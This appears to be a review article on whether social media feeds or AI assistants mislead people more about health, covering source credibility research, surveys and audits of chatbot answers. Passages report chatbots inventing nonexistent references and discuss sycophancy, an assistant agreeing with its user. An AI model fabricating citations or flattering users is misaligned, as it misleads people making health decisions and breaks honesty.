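# Health claims on social media and from AI assistants: how source and channel affect belief

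## Source, channel and message in health information

Health misinformation is any health claim that contradicts the best available evidence, whether or not anyone means to deceive. People have long encountered it in conversation, in print and on television, and they now also see it on social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and in the answers of AI assistants. AI assistants, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are programs that use a large language model to converse and answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers in communication, psychology and public health study whether people believe more false health claims after using social media or after using AI assistants, and why.

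Large studies have found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but a parent might still encounter the claim that the vaccine causes autism. In a social media feed, it might appear in a short video in which a mother describes how her son stopped talking a few weeks after his injection. In a chat with an AI assistant, it might appear in a wrong answer to the parent's question about the vaccine. The source is an identifiable person in the video and a program in the chat. The parent asked for the chatbot's answer but not for the video. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026) similarly reports that feeds often supply health information to people who are not looking for it, while chatbots let people ask clarifying questions. The video also comes with likes and comments from strangers, some of whom agree with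 the mother, whereas the chat shows nobody else's reaction. A parent who objects to the chatbot's answer gets a reply within seconds, but a comment under the video may get none. The video tells the story of one child, while the chatbot's answer probably reads like an encyclopedia entry.

Three terms help separate these differences. The source is the person, organisation or machine that the reader takes to be speaking. The channel is the route and form in which a claim arrives, such as a post in a feed or an answer in a chat. It includes the unrequested arrival of the video, the visible likes and the chance to reply. The message is the words and claims, apart from who says them and where. The audience is separate from all three. Parents who scroll through videos may differ in age, income or distrust of doctors from parents who type questions to ChatGPT. A difference of this kind, which existed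 before anyone used either channel, is a selection effect.

### Who the reader takes to be speaking

Readers often attribute a claim to someone other than the person who first made it. The mother in the video may have picked the claim up from a website. A chatbot's answer has no single author, because the model composes it from patterns in the writing of many people. Sundar and Nass (2001), in *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, proposed a typology of online sources based on the reader's perception. To test it, they had 48 people read the same six news stories through an online service. Some participants believed that news editors had picked the stories, and others believed that the computer, other users or they themselves had. Ratings of the stories differed significantly between the groups. The study is useful mainly for its design, because each group had only about a dozen people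 and they judged news rather than health claims. Nearly every later experiment on source labels (statements of who or what produced a message) uses the same design.

A post in a feed usually has more than one perceived source. Oeldorf-Hirsch and DeVoss (2019) describe the sources of a shared news post as layered, consisting of the outlet that published the story and the friend who passed it on. In *Source cues in online news*, Kang and colleagues (2011) gave 231 people a story and varied the credibility of the nearest source, which delivered the story, the credibility of the more distant source, and how much the topic mattered to the reader. Readers with little at stake relied mostly on the nearest source, while readers with a lot at stake weighed both. Someone casually scrolling through a feed may therefore judge a vaccine claim by the influencer who repeated it and hardly at all by where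 it came from. In a chat, the assistant is the nearest source and the websites behind its answer are the distant ones. Applying the 2011 result to chatbots is an inference that calls for caution, because a person who types a question about their own symptoms is probably more involved than a person scrolling past a video.

### Source credibility and the cues in a feed

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy a reader judges the source to be. Macmillan's textbook of social psychology still uses this two-part definition, which goes back to Carl Hovland's group at Yale in the early 1950s. A reader may judge a drug company to be expert but not trustworthy, and the mother in the video to be trustworthy but not expert.

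The founding experiment on source credibility included a health claim. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles on four disputed questions, one of them whether shops should sell antihistamine drugs without a prescription. The text stayed the same while the stated source changed, for example from a medical journal to a mass-market picture magazine. Immediately after reading, the share of students who had moved towards the article's position, minus the share who had moved away, was 23% for the credible sources and under 7% for the others. According to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook page on the study, the credibility of the source no longer mattered four weeks later. The usual explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember who made it. If so, an experiment that measures belief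 only straight after reading will overstate how much the source matters in the long run, and a dubious post may gain some of its influence after the reader has forgotten that it was dubious. Crano and Riffat, who revisit Hovland's theory for the internet age, argue that the new landscape has made it easier for people to accept absurd beliefs uncritically.

Abdullah, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Medication‐Related Information on Social Media*, asked 501 adults in Jordan what affects their trust in posts about medicines. Of these, 85% named the source and 62% named the platform. Just under half named the look of the content, and a similar share named a verified badge. Fewer named the number of comments (32%), likes (27%) or shares (25%). The team recruited through social media, and 38% of the respondents had a degree related to biomedicine, so the figures do not describe Jordan as a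 whole.

Anter and Kümpel (2026), in *Navigating Credibility on TikTok*, found a similar ranking through interviews. For a week, 46 German students aged 18 to 24 sent the researchers videos on politics or health from their own feeds, and each then discussed up to four of them in an interview. Most did not trust TikTok as a platform. They judged individual videos mainly by the authority of the account, and many accepted a video if it came from a known broadcaster or a doctor with a provable title. Evidence in a video made it slightly more credible, though few students looked it up. Likes shaped first impressions but rarely decided whether students believed a video, and a blue checkmark mostly strengthened trust in accounts they already believed. For health videos in particular, students relied on their own experience and gut feeling. When they did check something, they often looked only in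 the comments.

Both studies rely on self-reports, and people may not know what influences them. A reader could sincerely report ignoring likes and still be affected by them. Almost none of these cues exists in a chat with an AI assistant, which has no follower count, badge or comment section. That leaves the reader with the assistant's name, the wording of the answer and any links it includes.

### The machine heuristic and distrust of AI advice

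Hovland did not have to consider how people judge a machine as a source. Sundar later used the term machine heuristic for the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is more objective than a person. Readers who use it reason that a program has no grudge or vanity and sells no supplements, so they give its answer more credit than the same words from a stranger. Other readers assume that a program makes things up, knows nothing about their medical history or serves the company that owns it. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a general preference for human advice over machine advice. The two tendencies predict opposite effects from labeling an answer as machine-generated, and one person may have both, trusting a chatbot to explain a lab result but not to choose a treatment.

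Surveys show signs of each tendency. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Among those who had used AI for health, 65% said that its information being as reliable as a health care provider's was at least a minor reason for doing so, but only 18% called it a major reason. In the same poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to provide reliable health information, against 18% of people who had not (KFF, 2026). Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it, and a single poll cannot show which. Some people also use AI without trusting it. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) reports a Canadian Medical Association survey of 5,000 people in which 27% trusted AI for accurate health information and about half used it to diagnose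 or treat their own problems. In Britain, 39% of the 2,100 adults YouGov questioned in July 2026 saw no advantage in AI tools for health information. Testing which tendency is stronger when the wording is identical requires an experiment on source labels, such as *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026).

### How researchers measure belief

Studies in this field measure several outcomes, and a result for one may not hold for another. Rated credibility is how accurate or believable readers find a message, often scored on a seven-point scale. It is the easiest outcome to collect but the least direct measure of belief, because a person can find an article credible without changing their mind. Researchers can measure belief more directly by asking people how confident they are that a claim is true, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before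 and after they see the message. The difference is the belief change. Researchers also ask whether people intend to follow advice, such as how likely they are to vaccinate a child. Intention is closer to the behavior that affects health, but people do not always do what they intend.

Discernment is the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Suppose readers rate a set of true claims at 70 on average and a set of false claims at 40, so discernment is 30. If a warning label lowers both averages by 10 points, to 60 and 30, discernment is still 30. The label has made people more sceptical of all the claims, including the false ones, without making them better at telling true from false.

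To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert a difference into Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and s is the standard deviation, usually pooled over both groups. If one group ends at 45 and the other at 40 on the belief scale, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d of 0.2 means that a random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. If the standard deviation were 10, the same five-point difference would give a d of 0.5, so an effect can look larger just because the people in the sample are more alike.

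### Why a fair test holds the words constant

Suppose researchers show 200 people the mother's video and another 200 the chatbot's wrong answer. Afterward, average belief in the vaccine claim is 48 in the first group and 41 in the second. The seven-point gap could be due to the mother or the video format, or a story about a child could be more moving than a paragraph of prose. If participants chose which one to see, the groups' beliefs could also have differed from the start.

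An experiment can separate the effects of source and channel by randomly assigning people to groups, which makes the groups alike on average, and giving everyone the same text. A full design presents that text in four ways: a post under a person's name, a post under an AI assistant's name, a chat answer from a person, and a chat answer from an AI assistant. Comparing the names within one format isolates the effect of the source, and comparing the formats under one name isolates the effect of the channel. All four versions are realistic, since AI-run accounts post in feeds and some clinics answer patients by chat.

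Experiments that give every source the same text leave out natural differences in wording. A chatbot and an influencer rarely use the same words, and the chatbot's words depend on what the user has just typed. To study conversation, researchers have to let people talk to a working model and compare them with a control group, but then they cannot tell which feature of the conversation caused the effect. Neither kind of experiment measures how often people meet false claims in each channel. A channel with weak messages can still mislead many people if it delivers enough of them.

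### Who uses each channel, and why

In the United States, about as many people now use AI tools as social media for health information. KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults from 7 to 31 May 2026 and found that, at least once a month, 31% used social media for health information or advice and 29% used AI tools, a gap within the three-point margin of error. The share using AI tools was 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users. About seven in ten adults told KFF that they use each channel for health only occasionally or never.

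Which channel ranks higher depends on how the pollster words the question. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 and found that 36% got health information from social media at least sometimes, against 22% from chatbots. But when YouGov asked Americans where they turn first, 8% named AI tools and 5% social media. This is consistent with people consulting AI tools deliberately but coming across health information on social media while doing something else. Because 61% of Pew's chatbot users also got health information from social media, any comparison of "social media users" with "AI users" includes some of the same people in both groups.

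In KFF's May poll, social media use for health was highest among Hispanic adults (42%), adults under 30 (40%), adults with household incomes of $40,000 or less (40%) and Black adults (39%). AI use varied less, at about three in ten across income and education groups, and people aged 30 to 49 leaned more towards AI than the youngest adults did. Such differences are one reason to be careful with KFF's finding that people who use either channel for health at least weekly are more likely than others to endorse false vaccine claims.

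People also turn to social media and AI for different reasons. Among social media users, 36% gave as a major reason that they wanted to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences, and 35% wanted immediate information or support. Among AI users in KFF's earlier poll, 65% wanted quick information or support, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. Cost and lack of a regular doctor were each a major reason for somewhat under a fifth of both groups. The polls offered different lists of reasons, so they support only the broad conclusion that people go to social media partly to learn from others with similar experiences and to AI mainly for speed. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health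 find the information helpful.

In the May poll, 61% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information on social media, and 56% were confident that they could do so with information from AI chatbots. In the KFF poll that produced the 17% figure, by contrast, 56% were not confident about chatbots. Confidence was higher among people who used these sources more, especially for AI, where 69% of monthly users were confident, compared with 51% of everyone else. But confidence is a poor guide to skill. Abdullah and colleagues found that Jordanians who doubted their ability to spot inaccurate posts had higher odds of strongly trusting such content, which suggests that some people are confident because they believe little of what they see.

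Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Online Services as Sources of Health Information* reports a representative survey of 2,002 adults in Germany in August 2025. Among people who had searched online for health topics and knew of the service, 68% had used AI chatbots for such searches at least rarely, and 48% had used social media. Because more people knew of social media, the gap narrows to roughly 49% and 43% among all who searched. The question covered only deliberate searches, not health information that appeared unasked in people's feeds. Of the social media users, 59% had felt misinformed there frequently or occasionally, compared with 41% of chatbot users. For "frequently" alone, the figures were 23% and 6%. The pattern was similar among Americans in the Pew survey, where 7% of social media users and 18% of chatbot users called the health information they got there highly accurate. These figures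 reflect only the misinformation that people noticed, so they leave out cases such as a chatbot's wrong answer that the user believed.

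## Three views of which channel misleads people more

Writers disagree about whether social media or AI assistants do more to spread false beliefs. Some hold that social media causes most false beliefs and that assistants mostly correct them. Others think assistants are more dangerous because their errors are harder to notice. A third group doubts that the channel or the named source matters much, and focuses on how claims are worded and who reads them. Most of these writers have reservations about their position, and several were thinking more about politics than health.

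### Feeds as the main problem

The philosopher Dan Williams makes the case against feeds in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (*Conspicuous Cognition* newsletter, 3 March 2026). He argues that social media shifted influence from experts and editors to popular opinion, while large language models are "technocratising", meaning that they shift influence back towards experts. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes the essay at length, and Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to it.

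Williams argues that platforms favour posts likely to get a reaction, and that alarming or divisive posts get a lot. An audit by Milli and colleagues (2024), quoted in Asia Times, found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side more than a chronological feed did. But a false claim about a vaccine can spread without any hostility, so the audit supports Williams only on the general point about ranking. Reactions also affect the people who write posts. Williams describes "audience capture", in which writers drift towards whatever their followers applaud. An influencer whose posts about detox cures attract the most followers has a reason to write more of them.

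Social media also let people publish without getting past an editor or a medical journal, and Williams names quack science among the ideas that benefited. A feed may show users the same claim many times without their looking for it, and people tend to believe a claim more the more often they see it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

Williams thinks assistants differ on each of these points. Their makers compete to sell expert-level answers, and a company whose product gives out false medical claims risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. An assistant replies politely, with no audience to impress, and can take one person through the evidence on the point that bothers them. A parent who has watched the mother's video might ask why children so often first show signs of autism at about the age they get the measles vaccine. An assistant can answer that question, whereas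 a leaflet's author has to guess what worries readers.

Matthews's *Pro-social media* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He calls social media a diverging medium, because each user sees a different selection of facts, and language models a converging one, because they give nearly everyone the same answer. His main example is Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the platform X. After an immigration agent shot and killed a driver in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had tried to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which many of the conservatives in the conversation did not want to hear. Matthews thinks rival assistants agree because companies train them on much the same text. He compares them with American network news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when three broadcasters gave most households similar accounts of events, though he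 adds that those accounts were often narrow and slanted.

Some evidence on political questions supports the same view. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to examine how the most popular chatbots shape conversations about politics and society. He found that all of them nudge people away from extreme positions. Assistants may affect health beliefs similarly, since medicine also has an expert consensus for them to repeat, but he did not test health claims.

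Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, says it rests mostly on his experience of using language models. He also warns that experts are sometimes wrong, in which case assistants would spread the same mistake to everybody. Matthews worries most about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic assistant gives each person a different answer, as a feed does, and Matthews admits this may happen more often than he thinks.

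Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, dispute the argument about incentives. When a product is free and advertisers pay for it, they write, the money comes from capturing users' attention. If they are right, assistants that carry advertising will come to resemble feeds, and their present accuracy is a poor guide to their future accuracy. But this objection is a forecast about business models, and it doesn't settle whether today's assistants mislead people more than today's feeds do.

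### Whom doctors blame

Doctors treat people who use both channels, and in 2026 they blamed social media for misinforming patients far more often than AI chatbots. The Physicians Foundation's *The Effect of Misinformation and Disinformation* reports a survey of more than 1,000 physicians, conducted with the medical website Medscape. In the survey, 85% said that social media contributes to patient misinformation often or very often, and 74% said the same of influencers and of word of mouth. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) gives the figures for news coverage (58%), search engines (57%) and AI chatbots (about a third), and Fierce Healthcare's *Docs are seeing more patients influenced by mis- and disinformation* gives 43% for commercial advertising. Asked for the single most significant source, 48% of the physicians chose social media and 3% chose chatbots.

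The last two figures make the gap look wider than it is, because the question allowed only one answer and a source that every physician ranked second would get no votes. The comparison of 85% with a third is a better guide. Another 49% said that AI sometimes contributes, so about four in five physicians saw chatbots as part of the problem.

Low chatbot use probably does not explain the gap either, since about as many people in the KFF poll use chatbots for health each month as use social media. But feeds also reach people who may not think of themselves as using social media for health.

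A more serious limit is that physicians know only what patients tell them. They may never learn where a belief began, and a patient may mention a video but not the chatbot that later confirmed it. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may not book an appointment, and someone whom a chatbot talked out of a false belief has no false belief left to report, so the survey could understate both the harm and the good that assistants do. The results are physicians' impressions of influence, so using them to compare the two channels is an inference.

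The share of physicians who encounter misinformed patients at least a moderate amount of the time rose from 61% in 2025 to 69% in 2026. The use of AI for health information was growing over roughly the same period, but so many other things changed that the increase in that share is not evidence against either AI assistants or social media.

Doctors' own views of AI may also have affected their answers. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians, over 80% of whom use AI at work. Most accepted patients' use of AI for general questions about health and medications, but nearly half would never want patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Doctors who accept AI for general questions but not for test results may worry less about a chatbot that explains high cholesterol than about an influencer who sells a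 cure for it.

### Assistants as the greater danger

The argument that assistants mislead people more rests on what kind of errors they make and when they make them. In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, the communication researcher Xiaoli Nan (2026) traces how false claims are produced and how they affect readers. Because a language model predicts plausible wording, its wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and Nan distinguishes two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the material the model was working from, while extrinsic ones add something that nobody can verify from that material, such as an invented reference.

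DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, describe an error that one of them encountered. Doctors in an emergency department had diagnosed him with gallstones and told him to watch his diet. He searched Google, and an AI-generated summary described a diet that would supposedly get rid of gallstones, citing an article from the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital. The article debunked the diet as ineffective and risky. A reader who trusted the hospital's name and did not open the link would have believed the opposite of what the article said. A chatbot that searches the web and condenses what it finds could make the same error.

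Nan then explains why readers might accept a wrong answer. People tend to take fluent language as a sign of truth, and technical terms and orderly reasoning as signs of expertise. Assistants also tend to explain causes. A chatbot that wrongly linked the measles vaccine to autism might describe an immune reaction, then inflammation, then a change in the child's behavior. An explanation like this is easier to remember than a bare claim and harder to correct later. The assistant can also tailor the explanation to what the parent has typed about the child's age or family history, while most false posts are the same for every reader.

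Nan also fears that the machine heuristic could lead to "trust displacement", in which people come to rely on AI explanations more than on doctors and public health agencies. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) likewise cites recent research suggesting that people may place more trust in conversational AI.

A chatbot's wrong answer is also harder for others to correct, because only the parent sees it. When the mother posts her video, a nurse can object in the comments and a moderator can remove it. These checks often fail, but the young Germans whom Anter and Kümpel interviewed did look in the comments when they wanted to check a video. DeVerna and colleagues call the result of such private answers "scalable error". Health agencies used to vet a small set of advisories before releasing them, but they cannot check millions of answers that each fit one person's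 question.

How soon people act on a claim also matters. DeVerna and colleagues separate idle exposure, in which people come across health content while doing something else, from information seeking, in which they want an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether chest pain needs urgent attention may act on the reply within minutes, while someone who scrolls past a post about chest pain may have no decision to make. The consequences DeVerna and colleagues list include delayed care and false reassurance, which can occur without any lasting false belief.

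Neither Nan nor DeVerna and colleagues conclude that assistants mislead more people than feeds do. Nan compares AI-generated misinformation with misinformation written by people, and anyone can paste AI-generated text into a post, so her points about fluency and causal stories apply to feeds as well. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged false tweets to be true more often when the language model GPT-3 had written them than when people had. Only the tailoring to a user's questions, the lack of witnesses and the timing at the moment of decision are mainly features of chat.

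Nan also says that assistants can correct false beliefs through the same tailored conversation, and that newer models have safeguards, so findings from older ones may overstate some risks. Baydili and colleagues add that there is little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behavior or to clinical harm.

Assistants also have to judge claims that users give them. Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* reports on a test of 20 language models, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The models accepted mistakes more often in realistic doctors' discharge notes than in social media conversations. Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai in New York, who co-led the study, said that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The finding gives some support to both Williams and Nan. Models that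 accept fewer false claims from casual posts than from clinical notes filter out some of what circulates in feeds, but a false claim written in a doctor's style is more likely to get through.

### Words and audiences before labels

Both arguments so far assume that people absorb much of what they get from a channel. Other researchers doubt this, because readers already have beliefs and opinions about whom to trust. Respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) tended to trust either AI or humans regardless of the information's content or source. One wanted AI at least limited in fields such as health, while another thought AI could draw on more databases than a single human expert knows. If people react to the same source label in such opposite ways, its average effect could be close to zero even though it strongly affects individuals.

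In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) conclude from their experiment that message design and audience may affect acceptance more than source labels alone. Their participants still found advice more credible when it came from a human nurse.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that the people who consume most of it seek it out, so a larger supply changes little. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends the argument to politics, predicting that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than transform their views. It also questions whether anyone can durably change public opinion at scale. Health may be different, because a person with a new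 diagnosis often has no settled opinion about it.

Williams accepts much of this. *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Williams, 2025) argues that social media revealed and normalised popular beliefs that editors used to keep out, more than it manipulated the public. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* also questions the claim that platforms broke a shared sense of reality, and cites a survey in which 20% of Americans thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. On this view, people who distrust vaccines follow accounts that agree with them, so a survey that finds more false beliefs among heavy users of social media may reflect a selection effect. Williams can still hold that AI assistants improve matters, because he thinks they give people something other than what they already wanted.

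The view that emphasizes words and the view that emphasizes audiences partly conflict. If wording strongly affects belief, a channel that supplies more accurate wording should mislead fewer people, which is close to what Williams claims. But wording should matter little if audiences barely change their minds. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots weakened such beliefs even though people saw them as AI. This finding supports the doubts about labels but is evidence against the idea that people hardly change their minds.

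Format may also matter, even when the wording is the same. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland the same health texts as a ChatGPT answer, a forum post or an online article. False claims seemed more credible in the ChatGPT and forum versions than in the article version. This is close to a direct comparison of AI assistants and social media, though forums differ from social media feeds and the study measured credibility ratings rather than belief change. The result suggests that a conversational format makes false claims more credible, whether they appear to come from an AI or a stranger.

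### Where the predictions differ

Williams and Nan both assume that a fluent answer to a person's own question can change what that person believes. They disagree mainly about how often the answer is wrong and whether anyone notices. Evidence that assistants are nearly always accurate would make most of Nan's mechanisms reasons for optimism. Evidence that conversation barely changes people's beliefs would weaken both positions and strengthen the case for looking at audiences instead.

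The table shows what each view predicts. Some entries extend a view to questions its holders leave open. In the third row, an AI label "helps" if it makes readers more willing to believe the message.

| Question | Feeds are the main problem | Assistants are the greater danger | Words and audience matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the health content is false? | Much more in feeds than in assistants' answers | Perhaps less in assistants' answers, but readers miss more of the errors | It depends on what people look for, in either channel |
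| Does exposure change belief? | Repeated posts strengthen false beliefs, and assistants' answers weaken them | A single wrong answer can create a false belief, because the person asked for it | Only a little, and heavy users already differed from other people |
| Does the AI label help? | Somewhat, because the assistant seems neutral | Yes, even when the answer is false | Little on average, because some readers trust AI and others distrust it |
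| Does conversation add anything? | Yes, it lets the assistant answer a person's actual doubt | Yes, it lets a false answer fit a person's worries | Little, because the same arguments would work nearly as well in an article |
| Do partisans respond differently? | Feeds drive them apart, and assistants bring them closer together | Assistants that agree with their users drive them further apart | Yes, in both channels, in line with what they already believe |

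## How often each channel supplies false health claims

Williams's case against feeds and Nan's worries about assistants both depend on how often each channel is wrong. Researchers have measured the two channels in separate studies, counting posts, views, search results or people on social media and answers from assistants. Any comparison of the two channels' error rates is therefore an inference, and even two figures for the same platform may not be comparable.

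### False posts, and what they are a share of

Suppose a platform carries 100 posts about vaccines, 30 of them false, and each false post gets 20 views while each accurate one gets 10. A researcher would find that 30% of the content is false by counting posts but 46% by counting views, because the false posts received 600 of the 1,300 views. Someone who searches for "vaccine injury" and checks the first 20 results may find an even higher share.

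Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closest to counting views. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They searched for about 100 keywords per language on health, the war in Ukraine, climate change, migration and national politics. From the results they drew 500 posts per platform and country, giving a video with a million views 100 times the chance of selection of one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers then sorted the posts, set aside those about sport or entertainment, and calculated the share of false or misleading posts as

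P = false / (false + credible + unverifiable) × 100

Unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The formula leaves out posts that support a misleading narrative without stating anything false. When the team included those posts, TikTok's share rose from 25% to about 40%.

Health accounted for 43% of the false posts, more than any other topic. The most common false health message was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases, followed by the claim that conventional medicine is unnecessary or harmful. Health made up about 80% of the false posts on Instagram and about half of those on TikTok and Facebook. Multiplying these figures by the overall share of posts that were false on each platform suggests that false health posts made up roughly 12% of the posts on the five topics on TikTok, 7% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram. These percentages don't measure the share of health posts that are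 false, which would also require a count of the accurate health posts.

The share of false posts is probably lower in an ordinary feed than in the audit. Half of the audit's keywords were either typical of misinformation or ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", and ordinary feeds also include posts on other subjects, such as football and recipes. The Facebook and Instagram data came mainly from accounts with large followings, so they are weak evidence of what friends and relatives post. The results also varied by country, and on TikTok the false share was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain.

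The Mental Elf's *Scrolling for answers* describes a systematic review of mental health content by Alice Carter and colleagues (2026). The review covers 27 studies of 5,057 posts about conditions such as autism, ADHD and bipolar disorder, and does not weight posts by views. Most of the studies that defined misinformation defined it as factually inaccurate or scientifically unsupported claims. The table compares the review's averages with the European audit's.

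| Platform | Science Feedback: posts on five topics, weighted by views | Carter and colleagues: sampled posts on mental health and neurodivergence |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 35% |
| Facebook | 15% | 15% (two studies) |
| YouTube | 12% | 22% |
| X | 11% | 19% (one study) |
| Instagram | 8% | – |
| LinkedIn | 1% | – |

TikTok ranks worst in both columns, which is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on the method. But the review's average for each platform combines topics with very different rates. On YouTube, the share of misinformation was 6.7% for dissociative identity disorder and 57% for claustrophobia during MRI scans. The gap between types of creator was even larger. The University of East Anglia, where Carter did the research, reports that 3% of TikTok videos on ADHD by professionals contained misinformation, against 55% of those by other people. How much misinformation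 people see on an app may therefore depend heavily on whether they follow psychiatrists or wellness influencers.

The share of false claims in search results matters for people who search for health information. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast cancer misinformation in TikTok's search results, cites earlier work on YouTube which found that a user's viewing history changed the share of misinformation in search results, especially for vaccines. It also cites reviews that put the share of misinformation in health content on social media anywhere from 20% to 87%. That range mostly reflects differences in topic, platform and definition, so no single number within it describes social media in general.

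Surveys measure exposure as a share of people. *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains* (Çeleğen and Sarıöz, 2026) pooled eight survey studies and found that 59% of people reported having seen health misinformation on social media, but individual results ranged from 10% to 87%. Three of the eight analysed the same 2022 American survey, and even their figures ranged from 10% to about 35%. The researchers present the 59% as a summary of these studies, not an estimate for any population. Some of the surveys asked people whether they had noticed misinformation, which misses any false claims they believed. The 87% came from a Saudi survey on oral health that asked whether people had come across particular false claims, so it also counted claims they believed.

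### Audits of assistants' answers

AI assistants are easier to audit, because researchers can type in questions and have experts grade every answer, but the result depends heavily on which questions they choose. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Two experts rated an answer problematic if it could plausibly steer a layperson towards ineffective treatment or harm. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026), 49.6% of answers were problematic, with 30% rated somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

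The assistants gave much worse answers to open-ended questions than to closed ones. A closed question usually had one correct answer, such as whether a given vitamin prevents cancer, while an open one typically called for a list, such as which supplements prevent cancer. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the journal publisher's account of the paper, reports 40 highly problematic answers to open-ended questions. Highly problematic answers made up 19.6% of the 250, or 49, so only nine came from closed questions. One reason may be that a list contains more items that could be wrong, and one bad item can spoil the whole answer. People who are worried about their health probably ask many open questions, so an audit made up only of yes-or-no questions would overstate the assistants' accuracy.

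Tiller's team designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and acknowledged that this may have overstated the problem. The assistants did best on vaccines and cancer, where the scientific consensus is prominent, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Reports disagree about Grok. According to the publisher's release, 58% of its answers were highly problematic. According to ScienceAlert, 58% were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. ScienceAlert's version fits better with the finding that the five assistants did not differ significantly overall.

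Questions from patients produced lower but still high rates. Draelos and colleagues tested GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama on patients' medical advice questions. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and unsafe ones from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. In these audits, "problematic" is a broader category than "false". Tiller's experts also marked answers down for incompleteness, and graders can be too strict about that. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared clinicians with language models that graded chatbots' answers for completeness. When a model marked down an answer that the clinicians accepted, it was usually for an omission that did not matter.

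Companies have since replaced the models in both audits. A newer study, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, covered ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity, with 11 answers from each about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight of the 44 answers (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini. None of the 44 was potentially harmful. The error rate appears much lower than in 2025, but 11 answers per assistant is a small sample. Few people spread myths about wrist cartilage, and these two audits can't show how much of the drop is due to better models and how much to easier questions.

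Invented references have persisted longer. In Tiller's audit, no chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list. The rosacea study, which tested models from late 2025, found that between 18% and 50% of the references from ChatGPT-5.2 did not exist, as did between 10% and 58% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A fake citation is not itself a false health claim, but it can make one look better supported and harder to check.

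Expert graders also see clearer exchanges with chatbots than most users have. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* summarises a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* (2026) in which chatbots helped people make medical decisions no better than an ordinary internet search. Participants did not always ask the right questions, and the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations. The trial did not directly compare chatbots with social media.

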